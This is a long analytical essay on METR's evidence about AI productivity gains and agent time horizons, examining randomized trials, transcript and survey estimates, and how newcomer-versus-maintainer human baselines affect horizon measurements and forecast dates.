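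Completion times also do not measure changes in the work. Some developers told METR that they attempted different kinds of tasks with agents, or that code quality, tests and documentation differed between the two conditions.

### METR's conclusion and an independent reanalysis

METR thinks it is likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that the new estimates understate AI's effect on the participants. But it calls the data only very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is less cautious and states that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. That conclusion depends heavily on the argument about missing tasks, because the measured times are also compatible with a small slowdown.

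In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used METR's published data to look for differences in AI's effect across tasks and developers. Across the sample, completion times were 6% shorter with AI. They were 12% shorter on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% shorter on the rest. The developer who appeared to gain the most was 25% faster.

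These differences fit METR's explanation because they suggest AI helped more where developers expected it to. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no confidence intervals.

TFD also made a rough adjustment for the missing data. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, that the missing tasks have the extra gain seen on tasks with high forecasts, and that the missing developers resemble the one who gained the most. This gives a time saving of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favor a large effect and does not present 20% as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, because developers who refuse to work without AI may gain more than anyone who took part.

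### Time savings in agent transcripts

Since trials without AI are becoming harder to run, Amy Deng of METR (2026) tested a cheaper method in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*. She analyzed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR technical staff in January 2026. For each person and day, she calculated:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

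Deng measured time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. He used GPT-5 to estimate, from a condensed transcript, how long the work would have taken without AI. Deng instructed it to imagine an experienced engineer with full context and to count only work that succeeded.

The seven people's factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, with a median of 3.9. Including the uncertainty in each estimate, the range was about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. That might explain his higher factor, but he may also have used the extra agents for less valuable work.

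Deng considers the factors a soft upper bound on the true productivity gain. The selection problem in the transcripts is roughly the opposite of the trial's, because people use Claude Code mainly where they expect it to help. They also use it for work they would otherwise skip. In a sample of eight pull requests by one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the time the pull requests were estimated to take without AI.

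The estimates of time without AI also depend on the kind of worker GPT-5 assumes. Its instructions specify someone with full context, but its estimate of how much faster that context would make them is a guess. Deng notes that METR's staff usually specialize in the work they do, so they would often need less time than a typical experienced engineer. If they needed half as long as GPT-5 estimated, the median factor would fall from 3.9 to about 2.

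Deng could check GPT-5's time estimates against human estimates for only 34 transcripts. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and usually longer. When several staff members estimated their own time savings for a few days, all their estimates were below the calculated factors.

### What technical workers report

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median answers to three differently worded questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times as much value.

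METR's distinction between speed and value matters because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so measured by speed, she is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters to her research, the value of her work has barely changed.

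The answers are only perceptions, and METR gives several reasons to suspect that they are too high. About 2% of the people it contacted by email responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the misperception in the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

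The first trial can be used to roughly adjust the speed reported in the survey. Developers in the trial believed that AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents did the same, the median reported speed would fall from three times normal to two. However, there is no particular reason to expect the error to stay constant. The survey also covered many kinds of technical work, including by academics and managers, and did not isolate tasks in projects that people knew well.

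### AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic is a useful case because its employees use advanced models in a codebase they know. Earlier evidence came largely from surveys of its staff. In a May review, METR (2026) found that one survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to explain what employees were asked and how long they spent answering.

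METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines Anthropic's results instead of relying mainly on employees' impressions. The team spent 11 weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

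According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Under the main estimate, this would mean that AI alone had raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

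METR was measuring the company's progress, which can differ greatly from how fast individuals work. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that employees in informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days but still has to wait for a training run to finish, and trying more ideas does not guarantee finding better ones.

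The assessment is therefore indirect evidence that AI helps people with a lot of context. METR did not time employees with and without AI, so the results don't show how much AI changes completion time. Its measure of progress also relies on clearly specified benchmark tasks, even though the employees' own work requires much more context.

Readers also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's estimate of AI's share of the faster progress is a judgment, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest reason.

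Data on individual employees point in the same direction. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The study followed the same people over time, which avoids comparing skilled employees with less skilled ones. But employees may adopt a tool just when they have work that suits it, and Anthropic is studying the effects of its own products.

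### Newer trials and company data

The most recent controlled trial is a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

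Giving all participants the same task prevents them from withholding the tasks where AI helps most. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot compared two models and did not measure the total effect of using AI. It also did not use participants' own projects, where they might already know what to change.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomized trial that tested comprehension in 52 developers. Developers who used AI scored lower, except when they used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. If the same happens in ordinary projects, developers who delegate a lot may learn less of the context they need to check an agent's work later.

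Company data cover far more people but lack random assignment. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents increased coding productivity, but software output did not rise as much. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. An agent may therefore save time for the person writing a change but add work for a colleague who knows the code well enough to review it.

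In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began working with agents and found no such slowdown in reviews. Reviews became faster and less detailed, but the same happened in projects without agents, so agents were probably not the cause. The developers put in about as much coding effort as before and wrote more tests and much longer descriptions of their changes.

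### Whether the slowdown still holds

The 19% slowdown probably no longer describes experienced developers in late 2026. Both estimates from the second trial are speedups, and they are probably too low because of the missing tasks. Evidence from transcripts, surveys and Anthropic also suggests a speedup, although much of it tends to exaggerate the benefit. No trial has compared work with and without late-2026 models on developers' own projects, so the size of the speedup is unknown.

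Longer time horizons also make a slowdown less likely. With a one-hour horizon, the earlier calculation allowed at most 43 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking on a two-hour task. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, which raises the predicted success rate to 82% and the limit to 99 minutes. If a newcomer would need four hours for the task, the limit is still 86 minutes. These limits would be lower if success meant code that a maintainer would merge.

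Developers can still lose time on some tasks, especially short ones they already know how to do. The gains also don't mean that agents can replace people who have context. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

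## Human times for tasks of many hours or weeks

As agents moved from tasks of minutes to tasks of hours and days, METR could no longer time enough people doing them, so it now relies mostly on estimates of how long people take on its longest tasks. The best time horizon in November 2026 was about a working week, but the meaning of that figure depends partly on what kind of worker the estimators had in mind.

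Timing people on work this long is expensive. Four attempts at each of 30 week-long tasks would take 4,800 hours, nearly twice the 2,529 hours of human work used for the whole 2025 paper. Many of those attempts would also fail, and METR calculates human times only from successful ones.

### Estimates in place of timings

METR's January 2026 task collection, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or longer. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The previous collection had fewer than half as many tasks of that length, but METR had timed six of them.

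Estimates are much less common among the shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of tasks, or about 66, as having an expert's estimate. If 26 of these are the long tasks, roughly one in five of the shorter tasks has an estimate.

According to METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions, a researcher estimates a task's length if nobody attempted it or everybody who attempted it failed, sometimes after consulting an expert. The measured times therefore come from tasks that at least one contractor finished, while estimates are used for some of the tasks that every contractor who tried them failed.

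METR could check the estimates for tasks that a researcher had estimated before contractors completed them. About 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the task's true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. A task estimated at 20 hours could easily take anywhere from five to 80 hours.

If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the average of 26 estimates this noisy would typically be off by only about 23%. An error shared by all the estimates would remain. For example, researchers might imagine a colleague who already knows the right tools, which would make every estimate too short for an outside contractor. The check can't rule out such a shared error for long tasks, because so few of them have measured times.

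Human time estimates for these tasks depend on how much context the estimator imagines the worker having. For the self-contained tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, context probably matters less than the worker's skill.

The new collection changed the horizons of models that METR had already measured:

| Model | Horizon on 170 tasks (minutes) | Horizon on 228 tasks (minutes) | 95% interval on 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
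| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

These values are from January. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made recent models' horizons up to 20% too long.

Estimated time horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so growth looked faster. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old results for the earliest models. METR attributes the changes mainly to the choice of tasks and to random variation between runs. It had also revised the human times for 26 existing tasks.

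### The limit at 16 hours

By February, METR described even the larger collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is well beyond the length of any task METR had tested, since none was longer than 30 hours.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that she does not take the 12-hour figure literally because the collection has few very long tasks and the human times for these are more often guesses. She still concluded from Claude Opus 4.6 that her January forecast of a best horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year had been much too conservative.

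When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the collection, small details can move the estimate by hours. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails a task that takes people only a few minutes. When METR counted all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had only improved. Without those failures, the fitted curve could drop more steeply on hard tasks.

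A few tasks can affect a measured horizon just as much. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the collection, reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the collection's five RE-Bench research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at optimization problems.

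Errors in the human times probably make the longest horizons too long. A task can have an assigned time of 25 hours because it takes 25 hours, or because it takes 10 hours and somebody overestimated it. The tasks with the longest assigned times will include a disproportionate number of overestimates, even if estimates are right on average.

To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times with no noise. The result suggests that the best models' horizons should be about 30% shorter, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. In a simpler test, METR reduced every human time above eight hours to eight. The horizons of recent models fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated task times cannot be the main reason these horizons are so long.

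Timing maintainers instead of contractors would not remove these problems, which come from having too few long tasks, random error and the shape of the curve. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next set of measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that most human times in the new collection are estimates. Citing The Information, Faisal adds that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon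 now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. With the seven-month doubling time from the 2025 paper, they would grow just over threefold.

Errors in the estimated human times affect a recent growth rate more than a long-run one. Suppose the best horizon rises from four hours to 40 in a year, which is 3.3 doublings at 3.6 months each. If the estimates for the longest tasks are double the correct times, the true horizon is 20 hours and the doubling time is 5.2 months. If they are half the correct times, the doubling time is 2.8 months. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about ten times, so the same error at the end of that period would have changed the doubling time by about 10%.

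In his METR note on the measure's limits, Kwa similarly argues for trusting the long-run trend because the tasks' lengths span a factor of about 10,000. But he adds a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

This kind of error could arise from the type of worker estimators imagine. The times for short tasks come mainly from contractors without context. Suppose an estimator pictures someone who already knows the code and puts a long task at 24 hours, but a contractor without context would need 40. The scale then measures newcomers' time for short tasks and insiders' time for long ones. An agent's progress from short tasks to long ones would look slower than it would if METR had timed newcomers throughout. If estimators instead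 allow a newcomer too much time to learn the project, progress will look faster than it is.

### Tasks that need judgment

Models performed much worse on the new open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. But Faisal writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

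Some of this shortfall could be due to context. METR's researchers know which evaluations they already have, which ideas they have tried and what they need next. A capable outsider without this knowledge might propose something sensible that METR has no use for. If outside researchers attempted the same task and the same staff scored their designs blind, the results would help separate a lack of context from poor judgment.

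Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Context is a less convincing explanation for this result, because the task should require little knowledge of any particular organization. Newsroom America points to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

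METR doesn't yet have enough judgment tasks to establish a reliable trend or a separate time horizon for them. The tasks it has still limit what can be concluded from the week-long horizon. An agent that can complete a week of programming with a checkable result may still be unable to decide which programs are worth writing.

OpenAI reported a related gap in the same week. According to Faisal, its models do worse on real tasks that its employees assign them than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection. Faisal also cites calculations that the author and investor Ramez Naam made from data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

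Employees assign tasks from projects they already know, so context may well contribute to these differences. But real tasks also tend to have vaguer instructions and a stricter standard for success. If AI succeeded less often on them as a result, its horizon would be shorter no matter who supplied the human times. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 therefore combine several effects and don't measure the context gap alone.

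### Failed attempts and the baseliners' own horizon

Even the measured times have a weakness that grows with task length, because METR excludes failed attempts and contractors failed more often on long tasks. In the 2025 paper, contractors succeeded in just over half of their attempts overall. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's logistic curve for the contractors' results, which predicts a 22% success rate on tasks with a human time of 16 hours.

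Dropping failures shortens the human time whenever the people who failed would have taken longer than those who succeeded. Suppose two contractors finish a task in two and four hours and a third gives up after six. METR would use the geometric mean of the two successes, about 2.8 hours. Counting the third attempt as six hours raises the mean to 3.6 hours, which is still a lower limit because the attempt suggests that this person needed more than six. Kwa mentions this approach, called survival analysis, and agrees that it would increase the measured task lengths.

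It works less well when people fail for other reasons. Somebody who submits a wrong answer after 20 minutes, or leaves because another task pays better, has shown very little about how long a correct answer would take.

The post's figures imply that the contractors have a time horizon of about 1.5 hours. The curves for GPT-5 and the contractors cross at 4.5 hours, where GPT-5's predicted success rate is about 36% with the slope used in earlier examples (β = 0.86). A logistic curve through 36% at 4.5 hours and 22% at 16 hours reaches 50% at about 1.5 hours. By METR's method, these skilled professionals therefore have a shorter time horizon than GPT-5, whose horizon was 2.3 hours at the time.

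METR thinks this figure is too low because the contractors had poor incentives to complete long tasks. The bonuses could reward guessing or moving on, some contractors lacked the right expertise, and pay stopped after eight hours, so someone who needed 12 hours had little reason to continue. An employee with a week's work to do would normally keep going or ask for help.

Most of these reasons concern motivation and skill. Lack of context could also explain some failures, if contractors gave up because they could not find their way around unfamiliar code, but METR's tasks make that unlikely.

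### Comparing agents with human reliability

The post on underestimated horizons argues that the contractors' reliability, despite its faults, is a better standard than a fixed 50% success rate. People also fail more often as tasks get longer and harder. The contractors' curve predicts only 3% success on month-long tasks, so an agent that succeeded on 50% of them would far exceed METR's human results. If human level means a 50% horizon of one month, agents could outperform the people METR tested long before reaching that level.

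Its alternative is the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as the contractors. This is the length t* at which the two curves cross:

log t* = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

Here h_A and β_A are the agent's horizon and slope, and h_H and β_H are the contractors'. For GPT-5, t* is 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. The post finds that t* doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary horizon over the same period. By that standard, METR's horizons understate both how capable agents are and how fast they are improving.

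The measure is fragile because the formula's denominator is the difference between two slopes. As the slopes get closer, t* grows without limit, even if the agent has hardly changed. If an agent had GPT-5's horizon of 2.3 hours but a slope of 0.60 instead of 0.86, its curve would cross the contractors' at roughly 100 hours instead of 4.5. Both would succeed only about one time in ten on tasks of that length. METR has no tasks that long, so the comparison would be between two extrapolations.

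This had already happened with a real model by the time *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* was written. The figure in the title is about 845,000 years. The author accepts that such horizons are quite sensitive to the human results and that METR needs better ones, but argues that stronger human results would only delay agents reaching human level from early to late 2026.

The argument shows that 50% is an arbitrary standard. A company choosing between an agent and a freelancer should care how often the freelancer would fail. But the faster growth rate depends on data about human failures that METR has good reason to distrust, and it again comes from comparing agents with newcomers. If an agent surpasses contractors who gave up on unfamiliar work, that is weak evidence that it would surpass a maintainer who knows the code and has to finish the job.

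### How far errors in the human times move the results

METR treats each task's human time as exact when fitting its curves. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in these times when calculating the horizons, including uncertainty from small numbers of attempts and from estimated times. This made the confidence intervals 14% wider.

Counting failed attempts had a larger effect. The 28–47% increase would raise a 12-hour horizon to about 15 to 18 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that equals one to two months of progress.

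ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of all the human times being wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another. This moved horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would arise if METR's contractors were all somewhat slower, or all somewhat faster, than the workers a reader has in mind.

The differences between contractors mostly reflect skill, effort and luck, since none of them knew the projects. They can't be used to estimate how much faster a maintainer would be. On METR's internal issues, contractors took about 12 times as long as maintainers, which is far outside a range of a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

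Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is reassuring about the trend. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. This is realistic because METR says that contractors on software tasks had more experience than those on machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

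Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Their flexible curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures. Horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed most, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The flat region is therefore mainly a problem for interpreting older models.

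Nguyen and Fithian do not attribute the flat region to context, and their data cannot show whether context contributes to it. It might, because newcomers spend much of a short task getting oriented. If this orientation time varies between tasks for reasons that don't affect an agent, human time will be a poor guide to difficulty over that range. Timing people who already knew the setup would show whether the flat region disappears.

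They also plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into human time. After rescaling, the plot looked almost the same as METR's chart, so the steady improvement of AI models on these tasks does not depend on getting the human times exactly right. However, a claim that a model has reached 12 hours or a working week depends on those times, so the choice between timing newcomers and timing insiders matters for such claims.

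They also see no reason why the relationship should stay the same beyond 30 hours. If tasks that take humans a month were barely harder than tasks that take a week, a small improvement in a model could quadruple its horizon. If they were much harder, a real improvement could leave the measured horizon almost unchanged. METR's formula assumes a straight line, so it would not reveal either case.

Human time is harder to define for work that lasts months. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. A long task has to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. Kwa notes that most jobs of this length involve collaboration, whereas METR's original tasks are all self-contained and none includes a conversation with another person. He asks whether an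 AI with a three-year horizon should be able to replace somebody who gets regular feedback from a manager or somebody who works entirely alone. Much of a manager's feedback is context, so the two versions of the job could take very different amounts of time.

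## Whether newcomer times make horizons overstate readiness

The objection that METR times people who lack context can mean three things. Time horizons might be too long even for METR's own tasks, they might not apply to work that depends on context, or they might misrepresent how fast agents are improving. The evidence is strongest for the second problem. Correcting for it would move forecast dates later by about four months to more than two years, depending on how large the context gap is and how fast horizons are growing.

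### Evidence for each claim

Nobody can show that horizons are too long on METR's own tasks without timing people who already know those tasks' code, data and tools. METR has published no such times, but its recordings suggest that someone who didn't have to read the instructions or work out how to submit would be 1.3 to 4 times as fast on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. Saving those few minutes hardly matters on an eight-hour task, and the horizons of current models depend mostly on long tasks.

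Other choices about human times also affect the horizons, some in the opposite direction. In a note for METR on the measure's limits, Kwa estimates that different conventions could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Counting failed attempts, for example, would lengthen them, so it is unclear whether horizons on METR's own tasks are too long. The horizons are also imprecise. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over 20, and Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

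Testing whether time horizons carry over to work that depends heavily on context requires having agents attempt such work and timing both newcomers and insiders on the same tasks. METR's internal pull requests come closest to this test. They provide weak evidence that horizons carry over when task length is measured by newcomers' times, but not by maintainers' times.

Missing context doesn't always explain poor results on real work. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review considers the central question to be how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. The same job often depends on context and is hard to evaluate, because an insider who knows what the organization wants may also be the only person who can judge the result.

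Showing that the growth rate misleads would require measuring the context gap at several task lengths, since a constant gap leaves the doubling time unchanged. Running old and new models on the same high-context tasks would also help, since agents might be improving faster at programming than at using context.

The closest existing evidence is Kwa and colleagues' comparison of messier and tidier tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This is some reason to expect similar growth on less tidy work, but messy tasks don't necessarily need much context. The tasks compared were also much less messy than the messiest real work. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15 of their 16 messy properties, more than any of METR's tasks has.

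### The case for a correction

The simplest correction is to divide a horizon by the ratio of newcomers' to maintainers' times, which ranged from 5 to 18 on METR's internal issues. GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes then becomes 12 to 43 minutes of a maintainer's time. A manager who wants an 80% success rate would divide by about five again. With a ratio of 12, that would leave less than four minutes, enough for only the smallest jobs.

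The main reason to want some correction, given in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, is that the people who do most software work already have the context. The critique describes METR's trial of experienced developers as a step in the right direction. Witkin argues more broadly, in *Against the METR graph*, that the benchmark is not designed well enough to be used as it now is, as an indicator of AI progress.

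Samuel Albanie, a machine-learning researcher, draws nearly the opposite conclusion about forecasts from the same gap. In a comment on the first version of METR's paper, he predicts that horizons will grow faster than METR's trend.

Albanie takes a factor of ten as a rough measure of how much it helps to know a codebase well. He thinks most of that factor reflects time the maintainers had already spent learning the project, while the contractors had to learn it during the task. He acknowledges other causes, such as METR selecting its employees for skill at this kind of work.

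AI models can take in information much faster than people, but Albanie points out that agents don't receive much of what a new employee would see. His examples include chat threads, emails, future plans, meeting transcripts and records of earlier work on the same server. He calls this unused information a "context overhang". Companies keep it in forms meant for people, and sharing it with agents creates security risks, but he expects them to solve both problems because the information is so valuable.

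Once agents have context, Albanie expects them to gain at least most of the benefit that people get from onboarding. They might gain more, since a model could know a hundred relevant repositories and 100,000 chat threads, more than any employee could read. Many long and valuable tasks depend on context, so he predicts that horizons will rise sharply at first and more smoothly later.

If Albanie is right, agents' weakness on high-context work is partly temporary. His argument depends on agents using the information well, and the evidence for that is mixed. On METR's internal issues, the models had access to the whole repository but still could not write the comments that Issue 11 asked for. In the SWE-Gate benchmark, stating a reviewer's requirement in the instructions eliminated only about a third of GPT-5.5's violations. But neither test gave agents anything like the emails and meeting transcripts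 that Albanie has in mind.

The predicted rise in horizons also depends on whom METR times. If METR timed newcomers and let only the agents read the emails and chat threads, horizons would rise partly because the comparison had become unfair to the newcomers. If it timed insiders instead, the same tasks would count as shorter, and horizons might not rise at all.

Horizons have grown faster since 2024 than METR's original seven-month trend, as Albanie predicted. But METR measured that growth mainly on tasks that need little context, so the faster growth is not evidence for his explanation.

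### Why dividing by 12 can overcorrect

The average 12-fold gap comes from issues where the maintainers had a large advantage, but insiders would have little advantage on most of METR's benchmark tasks. Dividing a horizon by 12 therefore doesn't give the time insiders would need for those tasks.

Converting a job's length from maintainer time to newcomer time is more accurate than correcting the horizon. Suppose a maintainer needs an hour for each of two jobs. A newcomer would need four hours for the first, a change to old, complicated code, and 70 minutes for the second, a stand-alone script. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and the slope from earlier examples (β = 0.86), METR's formula predicts 36% success on the change and 61% on the script. A single correction to the horizon would give the same prediction for both, because both take the maintainer an hour.

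This method assumes that a newcomer's time is the better predictor of an agent's success on high-context work. The results on METR's internal issues weakly support this assumption.

The contractors' skill is another reason to avoid a fixed correction, because it partly offsets their missing context. For example, if knowing the project makes people six times as fast, and METR's contractors are twice as fast as an average engineer with the same context, then an average employee on her own project is only three times as fast as a contractor who is new to it. These numbers are hypothetical because METR has not measured the two effects separately.

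Kwa thinks engineers at an AI laboratory would be faster than METR's contractors even without context, so skill and context would both widen the gap there. The right correction could therefore be much larger for a laboratory trying to automate its own research than for an ordinary software company.

A separate reply is that agents start without context too. METR says it makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both agents and people. If the aim is to compare ability, a newcomer is the fairer baseline, since an insider who beats an agent on a project the agent has never seen may have won only because she had more information.

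A company may instead want to know whether an agent could take over its employees' work. Those employees already have the context, which gives them a real advantage however they got it. Whether the comparison is fair to the agent matters only if the company can give the agent the same information.

The choice of human worker also affects how cheap agents look. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would be paid for the same task at $143.61 an hour, the average pay of a mid-level Google engineer. Their human times come mostly from newcomers. If a job takes a newcomer 12 hours and a maintainer one hour, a tenth of the newcomer's pay is $172, which is more than the maintainer's $144. If the newcomer takes 2.3 hours instead, a tenth of their pay is only $33. Many runs cost much less than a tenth, but a 90% saving over a newcomer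 could disappear when a maintainer is available.

Even a horizon based on the right person's completion times would not show which jobs an agent is ready to take over. In his METR note, Kwa points out that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially if mistakes are costly and hard to detect. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix.

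Jobs may also differ from METR's tasks in ways that matter more than context. Kwa reports that horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because the models had trouble interpreting the screen. For a job that requires a lot of clicking through programs, that difference would matter more than a 12-fold context gap.

### How much a gap delays forecasts

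A forecast based on METR's trend estimates when the best horizon will reach some threshold, such as 40 hours. If the horizon is h₀ now and doubles every D months, it reaches a threshold of T hours after

D × log₂(T / h₀) months.

If the threshold refers to T hours of a maintainer's work, and a newcomer takes k times as long, the measured horizon has to reach kT hours instead. That takes

D × log₂(kT / h₀) = D × log₂(T / h₀) + D × log₂(k) months.

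The delay is therefore log₂(k) doublings. It does not depend on the current horizon or, as long as k is constant, on the threshold. The table gives the delay at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and at the original seven months:

| Context gap | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 12 | 3.6 | 13 months | 25 months |
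| 18 | 4.2 | 15 months | 29 months |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays readiness about as much as a fivefold context gap, because 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% horizons. With a 12-fold context gap as well, the combined factor is 60, and the delay is 21 months at the faster rate or 41 months at the slower one.

Even a large error in the horizon thus has a fairly small effect on a long-range forecast, while an error in the doubling time has a large one. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1's 39-minute horizon and a threshold of one month, or 167 working hours. Reaching that threshold takes about eight doublings, which is 4.8 years at their doubling time of 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

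On the same assumptions, a context gap of 12 would delay the forecast date by 2.1 years. The gap would have to be about 250 to delay it as much as doubling the doubling time would.

Progress since then has changed the forecast more than any plausible context gap would. The 2025 paper's central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. If the best horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 167 hours around July 2027. A constant 12-fold context gap would delay that to about August 2028, which is still earlier than the original estimate, even though that estimate didn't account for context. However, the recent growth rate is much less certain than the long-run rate.

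### Whether the gap shrinks on longer tasks

These delays assume that newcomers take k times as long on every task. The four timed pull requests suggest that they don't, because the newcomers seemed to have a fixed cost of about 70 minutes for getting oriented. A straight line through the four pairs of times gives:

newcomer's minutes ≈ 70 + 2.1 × maintainer's minutes

Dividing by the maintainer's time m gives the context gap:

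k(m) ≈ 70/m + 2.1

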